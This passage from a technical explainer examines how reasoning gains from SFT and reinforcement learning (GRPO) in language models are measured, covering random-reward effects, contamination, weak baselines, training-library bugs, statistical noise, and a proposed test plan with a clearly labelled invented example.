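| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
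| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model. OLMo2-7B gained only from correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards either left the Llama models' scores unchanged or lowered them. Even the Qwen model gained little on AIME 2025 from rewards other than the correct answer, which changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the others. After training with rewards assigned by coin toss, it wrote code in 95.6% of answers. Making it start every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Much of the gain therefore comes from eliciting a method that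 happens to suit this model.

It is less clear why rewarding answers by coin toss would push a model in any direction. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn the reward, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the limit GRPO puts on how far one update can move a token's probability, usually 20% up or down. If a token has a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never limits upward pushes but stops downward ones at 0.68. The model therefore drifts towards whatever it already prefers. For a token with a probability of 0.5, both limits apply and the drift mostly disappears.

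The first version of the paper did not settle what caused the gains. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping and state that such gains don't reflect a real improvement in capability.

### The dispute over the explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the score often rose when they turned it off. They argue that stronger models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. As evidence, they trained a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with random rewards and no clipping, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 updates before the training collapsed. But DeepSeek had reported 89.1% for this model, so the run may only have recovered part of the score lost to a tight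 token budget or an unsuitable prompt.

In experiments by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, GRPO with random rewards raised the score with one random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) and lowered it with another. Scores stayed flat with algorithms that don't use clipping. A single successful run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

Yan and colleagues looked for memorisation inside the network. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more and more predictable to the model, while the full text became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The team could also raise or lower the Qwen model's score on contaminated benchmarks by scaling certain neurons up or down. This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gains. It doesn't show how much, because the team treated every question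 that went from wrong to right as leaked, which would include questions on which training only fixed the format. The team also counted Minerva as contaminated, although Wu's completion test had found almost no sign of contamination there.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, since random rewards also work on newly generated school problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. Random rewards did little until the checkpoints from mid-training, when the model started to learn from selected, task-focused data.

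One experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the instruction was also removed, no run scored above 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from random tokens, so it must already have been able to solve these problems.

But the best runs exaggerate the effect. In another experiment, a checkpoint that started at 13.5% reached 80.0% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its accuracy uses the information about correct answers that the rewards left out.

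*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and describes the question as open. These explanations are partly compatible, because clipping could cause the drift while pretraining determines whether drifting towards behaviour the model already had helps.

Developers can use the effect without knowing its cause. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a run with meaningless rewards as a control. If several such runs produce, on average, most of the gain seen with real rewards, the real rewards added little.

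### A starting score that is too low

Most of the coin-toss gain disappears if the untrained model is measured differently. All the scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

| Model and prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, Shao's default prompt | 49.4 |
| Untrained, retested by Hochlehnert's team | 64.3 |
| Untrained, told to use Python | 64.4 |
| Untrained, meaningless placeholder text added | about 69 |
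| After coin-toss rewards | 70.8 |
| After correct rewards | 78.5 |

The placeholder result comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team. From a baseline of 64.3%, random rewards add 6.5 points and correct rewards add 14.2. The 7.7-point difference between them is the same whichever baseline is used, which is one reason to compare trained models with each other as well as with their starting point.

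Underestimating the starting model is a common mistake. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers against official or standardised scores and found it in most of them. Some of the trained models scored lower than their starting model did when it was measured properly. The official scores often used worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison isn't exact, but a method that claims to improve reasoning should beat a better prompt. The control is to choose the best ordinary prompt, sampling settings and answer format separately for each model, including the starting model.

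### Two software faults that weakened SFT

Faulty training can also make a baseline too weak. A series of mixed-policy methods, which combine a teacher's traces and the model's own attempts in a single training stage, had appeared to beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced these apparent gains to faulty SFT in the baselines.

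The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch of long traces rarely fits in a graphics processor's memory, so the library processes it in parts.

1. It splits the batch into micro-batches.
2. For each micro-batch, it computes a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the loss.
3. It adds up the gradients.
4. It passes the total to the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights.

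Many teams keep the optimiser on the CPU to save GPU memory. From September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient there and silently dropped the rest. With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the examples had no effect on the model. The fault could affect any software that used DeepSpeed with this setting, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. DeepSpeed has since adopted a fix.

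The second fault was in how OpenRLHF and some other packages averaged the loss. Let S_b be the total loss in mini-batch b, n_b its number of response tokens, and B the number of mini-batches. The correct average and the faulty one are

$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b n_b} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \frac{S_b}{n_b}$$

Suppose one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 9,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The correct average over all tokens is 0.55. Averaging the two mini-batch averages gives 0.75 instead, because each token in the smaller mini-batch then counts nine times as much as a token in the larger one. With reasoning traces, this error gives too much weight to the short ones.

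Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, fixing each fault in turn. Each score is an average over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, from three training runs.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate package without either fault | 53.8 |

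The last row is the best evidence that the repair is right, because the results of two independently written programs now agree. Running the same SFT in a second package as a control would also have exposed the faults earlier.

The team then added 500 GRPO updates and compared the result with five mixed-policy methods. It also ran two of these methods itself, LUFFY and ReLIFT. The mixed-policy scores below are the published ones, except for ReLIFT's, which come from the team's own run because its published results lack one of the benchmarks.

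| Training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 |

The corrected pipeline had the highest mathematics average, by 3.8 points, though SRFT still led on the general benchmarks. With only 50 GRPO updates at a higher learning rate, the pipeline reached 55.6 in mathematics and used less total computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 43.7 over five mathematics benchmarks, against 21.5 for the best mixed method. After SFT, the Llama model began reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60%, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never rose above 30%. This difference fits the view that a cold start helps by making successes common enough to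 learn from.

Training settings, rather than software, weakened at least one baseline. SRFT used a learning rate ten times lower for SFT, along with a larger batch, and these settings lowered its baseline by 5.5 points.

The case is strong but has gaps. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the SFT settings behind ReLIFT and HPT, and they ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below its published result, though even the published score is well below that of the corrected pipeline. Three of the Llama scores come from papers that used a different prompt. Nobody has tried a mixed method on top of a properly trained SFT model, where it might still help.

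The corrected SFT model scored 24.6% on GPQA, about what guessing would give, so the correction doesn't show that SFT alone transfers well to science. GRPO raised the score to 40.6%, but answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, so some of that gain may have come from the model finishing more answers.

### Luck and scoring

If a model answers each of n problems once and is right with probability p, the standard error of its score is

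$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a model scores 50% on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the standard error of its accuracy is 9.1 percentage points. If two such models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 12.9 points, so even a 20-point lead could be luck.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure must be a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent attempts at 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The variation is still larger than many published gains. The reported gains for the OpenRS models were 10 to 15 points over their starting model. But averaged over ten seeds, the three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model.

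The team recommends at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Averaging over seeds reduces the random variation from sampling answers, but not the variation from the choice of problems. If a model always solves 15 of the 30 problems and never solves the others, it scores exactly 50% on every run, but its score on another 30 problems could easily differ by 9 points. Only using more problems fixes this, though comparing two models problem by problem on the same set also helps.

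Evaluation settings that papers often don't report can change scores as much as the seed does. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8. One SFT model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another. Using the same prompt format for every model may also be unfair, because instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat format, while the untuned Qwen base models in Wu's experiments did worse with it.

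The scorer also has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. An exact text match marks one wrong, so a model can raise its score by learning the expected notation. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using a checker that tests whether two expressions are equal, and publishing the model's full outputs so that others can regrade them. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that training can turn a model's refusals to answer into confident guesses. Some guesses will be right, so accuracy rises even if the model knows nothing new. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately would reveal this.

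### Which view each error favours

Several of these errors can support either side, depending on what the experiment compares.

| Error | How it can favour "SFT only imitates" | How it can favour "SFT teaches reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Damaged traces seem harmless because the model recalls the answers | Recalled answers count as solved problems |
| Starting score too low | Even poor examples seem to produce most of the gain | Learning the answer format counts as better reasoning |
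| Faulty or badly tuned SFT, or too little training | SFT looks worse than it is, and reinforcement learning looks better by comparison | |
| Answers the scorer can't read | A model fine-tuned in a new style seems to have forgotten other subjects | An untrained model seems unable to solve problems that it can solve |
| Luck on small benchmarks | A real difference between good and damaged traces goes unnoticed | A lucky run looks like transfer |

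If a poor prompt lowers the untrained model's score, damaged traces appear to preserve more of the gain from training than they do. Yang's model scored 37.8 before training, 64.0 after training on correct solutions, 62.6 on solutions with wrong answers, and 52.4 on disordered solutions. Suppose a better prompt would have brought the untrained model to 55. Solutions with wrong answers would then keep 84% of the gain instead of about 95%, and disordered solutions would keep none of it. The conclusion would change from structure hardly mattering for short solutions to structure being essential.

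Errors in comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning more consistently favor reinforcement learning. The software faults, the low learning rate and stopping too early all make SFT perform worse, while contaminated benchmarks make reinforcement learning on Qwen models look better than it is. Published comparisons therefore probably understate SFT relative to reinforcement learning, even where they overstate both methods' gains over the starting model.

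## A test plan for one training run

Few teams can run every test researchers have used on cold starts, but a small team with one training recipe can run enough to distinguish most of the explanations. The plan below needs four models, three control runs and six measurements, starting with those that take the fewest resources.

### Four models

The team trains three models from the same base model: one with SFT only, one with reinforcement learning only, and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Both reinforcement learning runs use the same problems, number of attempts, updates and token budget. The team then compares the scores of all three models and the base model on each test.

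| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| SFT − base | What imitation adds on its own |
| RL − base | What practice with a checker adds without demonstrations |
| (SFT + RL) − SFT | What practice adds after a cold start |
| (SFT + RL) − RL | What the cold start adds to the finished model |

The last difference matters most for deciding whether to keep the cold start. A fifth quantity, the interaction, compares the gain from reinforcement learning with and without a cold start. If s is a model's score,

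$$I = s_{\text{SFT+RL}} - s_{\text{SFT}} - s_{\text{RL}} + s_{\text{base}}$$

The interaction is positive if reinforcement learning gained more after the cold start than without it, and negative if it gained less, as happens when the two stages partly do the same job. If the base model scores 30% only because it presents its answers badly, and either stage alone raises that to 50%, then doing both also gives 50% and the interaction is −20 points. Scores near 100% also lower the interaction, because the model trained with both stages has no room to improve.

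A positive interaction can seem more important than it is, because the model without a cold start may have failed only because its answers were badly formatted or cut off. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training in several stages, reports that on search tasks, reinforcement learning without SFT produced fewer validly formatted answers and more answers cut off at the limit. The team should therefore report the share of attempts that finish and the share with a readable answer beside every score.

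### Three control runs

**SFT on damaged traces.** The team shuffles the steps of each trace, keeps the final solution unchanged, and trains the base model on the result for as many updates as the model trained on intact traces. If the two models gain equally, the order of the steps did not matter. Mao and colleagues used a related control, SFT on solutions with the numbers masked.

**Reinforcement learning with random rewards.** This run starts from the SFT model, and a coin toss decides each reward. Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Replacing the answer key with any other would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged. The proof no longer applies if anyone uses the real answers to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop, so the team must fix the number of updates in advance.

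One such run is close to useless because results vary so much between runs. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint eight times with random rewards, from a starting score of 13.5%. The average gain was 26.8 points, but it came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Four runs are a bare minimum, and the team should report their mean.

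In **rejection fine-tuning**, the SFT model trains on its own correct attempts at the reinforcement learning problems, with new attempts in each round. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that this is the fair baseline for reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT examples may contain none of the model's rare successes, so if reinforcement learning beats ordinary SFT, that may show only that a checker is good at finding those successes.

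### What to fix before training

The team should write down the following before the first update:

- the test problems, with their changed-rule versions and the second subject
- the prompt, sampling settings and answer checker for each model
- the training token budget and the larger one used for testing
- the rule for choosing checkpoints
- the main comparison, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice

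The sampling settings should be tuned on a separate set of practice problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the temperature for each model and then keeping it for every test. The temperature should be chosen to make the score fair rather than to make it steadier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which setting the temperature to zero triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling can reach, because the model then always or never solves each question it used to solve only some of the time.

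The team should save several checkpoints during SFT, because Ren and colleagues found that scores outside the training subject can drop before they recover. The team can choose among the checkpoints by comparing their scores on the practice problems, but should distrust any checkpoint saved while answers were still getting shorter.

It also helps to test the base model twice before training, since any difference between the two scores is noise. Yang did this on a fixed set of problems before a training run, and also registered a prediction that reliability in the 20 public models would rise by less than 3 points. The prediction held for physics and mathematics together but failed for physics alone. Without the written record, Yang could easily have reported only the combined result.

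### How small a difference 500 problems can show

Suppose each model makes one attempt at each of 500 problems and scores near 50%. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or 3.2 points. A gain of 6 points would be barely distinguishable from luck. The interaction involves four scores, so its standard error is 4.5 points.

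Testing both models on the same problems usually helps, because they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, problem by problem. At r = 0, pairing changes nothing. At r = 0.5, which here means that one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the problems, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. That is a realistic figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as that of a single score.

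More attempts per problem reduce the standard error further. Wang found that on MATH-500 the noise from the choice of problems was typically less than half the noise from sampling answers. If the ratio is exactly half, eight attempts per problem bring the standard error down to 1.2 points. With the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, a test will detect a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time.

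| Design with 500 problems | Standard error (points) | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Paired, one attempt | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| Paired, eight attempts | 1.2 | 3.4 |

In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 programming tasks. The difference between their results was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone, and 3.5 with both pairing and averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints.

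In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. The example uses 1/9 as the variance of the paired difference, but its assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 730. It also assumes that answers have no random variation. With one sampled attempt per problem and r = 0.5, the number of questions needed is about 2,200.

These figures are too optimistic for two reasons. First, if a program generates ten variants of each problem, the variants are not independent of one another. Miller found that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error. Second, a team that compares seven models on several tests will find some differences by chance. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, accounts for grouped problems and corrects for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026)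 describes a single test of whether several models' scores could all be equal, which a team can run before comparing pairs.

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. A small standard error shows that one trained model is better than another, but a model from a second run of the same recipe might not be better.

### Six measurements, cheapest first

1. **Fresh problems of the training type.** Each model makes eight attempts at 500 problems written after the base model's training data was collected. If there is no gain here, the rising reward came from memorised problems or a quirk of the checker.
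2. **A larger token budget.** The team lets every cut-off attempt continue to, say, four times the limit. Continuing gives the same result as sampling with the larger limit from the start, as long as the prompt doesn't mention the limit, so it costs only the extra text.
3. **Changed rules.** The same problems return with one condition altered, so that the practised method gives a wrong answer unless the model adapts it.
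4. **Another subject.** The problems need checkable answers, and the base model should already solve some of them.
5. **Many attempts at failed problems.** The team takes the problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got all of them wrong, and samples 256 new attempts from both models. It then does the same for problems the trained model failed.
6. **Edited traces.** The team stops traces early or plants errors in them, and records whether the answer changes.

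Early results can make later steps unnecessary. If the whole gain disappears at step 2, there is little point in looking for new abilities at step 5.

In step 4, the team should count unanswered questions separately. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no answer to 1,136 questions in a factual test, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size left 102 unanswered. On the questions that all models of that size attempted, the distilled model was slightly less accurate, at 10.5% against 12.5%.

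Like Yang's measure of reach, Step 5 runs in both directions to cancel out luck. When Yang gave the models 24 more attempts, the RL-trained models solved 23% of the problems their starting models had failed, and the starting models solved 27% of the problems the trained models had failed. The new attempts also have to be separate from those used to pick the problems, because otherwise the selection alone will produce a gain.

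For step 6, the team should keep the instructions it gave the teacher model. Yu and colleagues told o3-mini to write traces that a verifier could follow to the same answer. That instruction may explain part of the rise in sufficiency after their cold start.

### Published protocols

Three published protocols overlap with this plan, and each is stricter than it on some point.

| | Hochlehnert and colleagues | *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* | Yang |
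|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | At least ten seeds on small benchmarks | At least three seeds | Eight attempts per problem |
| Budget | Long enough to avoid cut-off answers | Same number of attempts and settings for both models | At or above the training limit, and the next size up |
| Contamination | Compares older and newer contests | Screening, plus one clean test set | Includes recent contest problems |
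| Many attempts | Up to ten | Accuracy plotted against the number of attempts | 56 more on disputed problems |
| Refusals and confidence | Not covered | Required | Not covered |

All three were written to check claims about finished models, so none requires separate SFT and RL runs from the same base. Without those runs, they can show that a gain is real but not which stage produced it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* makes the best case for an addition to the plan, which is to measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

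### From results to readings

The table applies to any two of the models, with the earlier one as the starting model. Finishing has its own row because a model that stops in time has changed more than its layout but may not reason any better.

| Reading | Fresh problems and larger budget | Changed rules and new subject | Many attempts at failed problems | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | Gain disappears when a person regrades the old answers | No gain after regrading | No net gain after regrading | Damaged traces give most of the gain |
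| Finishing | Gain disappears at the larger budget | Gain only where answers used to be cut off | Few problems qualify, since attempts must finish | Rejection fine-tuning gives much of it |
| Elicitation | Gain remains, and a useful habit becomes more common | Gain where the model already knows the material | Starting model also succeeds, but rarely | Random rewards may give part of it |
| Better reliability | Gain remains, with the same methods and fewer slips | Gain where the same methods apply | Starting model also succeeds | Rejection fine-tuning gives part of it |
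| Acquisition | Gain remains, mostly on problems that were never solved | Gain where the new method applies | Only the trained model succeeds, repeatedly, and the reverse is rare | No control matches it |

A sudden jump in the score is not a sign of acquisition. Li and Liu consider training that rewards good answers but penalises moving away from the starting model, with strength β. At the optimum, each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If a model is right 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2, the success rate rises to 60% using only answers the model could already produce.

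### An invented case

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A team gives a base model a cold start on long mathematics traces, then trains it with GRPO under a limit of 8,000 tokens. The average training reward rises from 0.28 to 0.56. The team decided beforehand that a difference of less than 5 points would not matter. The table gives accuracy in per cent on tests of 500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The paired standard error is 1.2 points.

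| Model | Fresh, 8,000 tokens | Fresh, 32,000 tokens | Changed rules, 32,000 | Physics, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 31 | 24 | 22 |
| SFT only | 28 | 50 | 41 | 31 |
| RL only | 39 | 40 | 26 | 24 |
| SFT, then RL | 56 | 57 | 42 | 33 |
| SFT on shuffled traces | 17 | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| SFT, then random rewards (mean of four runs) | 33 | 51 | 41 | 30 |
| SFT, then rejection fine-tuning | 46 | 55 | 42 | 32 |

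On fresh problems with the 8,000-token training limit, reinforcement learning after SFT adds 28 points, which agrees with the reward. With a 32,000-token limit, it adds 7. The SFT model had finished only half of its attempts within 8,000 tokens, so three quarters of the apparent improvement came from the tighter limit. The interaction between SFT and reinforcement learning also changes, from +19 points at 8,000 tokens to −2 at 32,000. The two stages seem to depend on each other at 8,000 tokens mostly because reinforcement learning shortens the long answers that the model learned to write during SFT.

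The remaining 7 points are real (95% interval 4.6 to 9.4), but they don't carry over to changed rules. The gain there is 1 point, and its interval of −1.4 to 3.4 rules out a gain of the size the team cared about. The 2 points in physics could be due to chance.

Random rewards account for about 1 of the 7 points, so the model learned from correct answers. Rejection fine-tuning accounts for 5, and its 2-point shortfall is within the noise, so the team can't claim that it needed reinforcement learning to get this gain.

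Next, the team looks for new abilities. On 60 of the fresh problems, the SFT model finished all eight attempts but got every one wrong. The team gives both models 256 new attempts at each of these problems. The SFT model solves 49, and the model with reinforcement learning solves four of the other 11. The model with reinforcement learning leaves ten of the 60 unsolved, and the SFT model solves three of those. A net gain of one problem in 500 is no evidence that the model acquired new abilities from reinforcement learning.

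The cold start adds 17 points to the finished model's score at either budget and 16 under changed rules, and shuffled traces produce none of these gains. The base model fails 30 problems on every attempt, including 256 new attempts at each, and the SFT model solves 21 of them. But the SFT model writes about nine times as much per attempt. To match that amount of text, the team gives the base model 2,304 attempts at each of the 21, and it solves 12. Even if the SFT model always solved the other nine, they would account for only 1.8 points of its 19-point gain over the base model.

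Finally, the team plants an arithmetic error in each of 200 traces. The SFT model still reaches the right answer in 62% of them, and the model with reinforcement learning in 64%, so better error correction probably doesn't explain the higher reliability.

The best reading is that the cold start mainly elicited a way of working that transfers, though the model may have acquired the ability to solve nine of the problems. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to finish in time and made it somewhat more reliable on familiar problems. The team would have credited reinforcement learning with nearly all of the improvement if they had looked only at the reward curve.

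### Readings that stay ambiguous

The results on the nine problems are the hardest to interpret. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and more failed attempts would lower that bound but never bring it to zero. For this reason, Li and Liu define what a model can do relative to a budget, so two teams with different budgets can give different answers and both be correct. None of these tests can rule out that the model remembered a solution from pretraining.

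Elicitation and reliability overlap even in principle. A model that checks its work more often leaves fewer errors uncorrected, which could be described as either elicitation or improved reliability. Counting the checks helps only if the team can also tell which ones caught an error.

The controls also have limits. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gains from random rewards might be starting to combine what it knows, or might only be choosing its words better. Damaged traces can't distinguish mimicry from elicitation, and when a planted error has no effect, we can't tell whether the model corrected it or ignored it.

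The choice of test can also determine the result. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), researchers who find that reinforcement learning creates new skills often use artificial tasks. A team that tests only school mathematics, or only puzzles, may reproduce one side's result without learning whether the same model would give the other side's result on different tasks.
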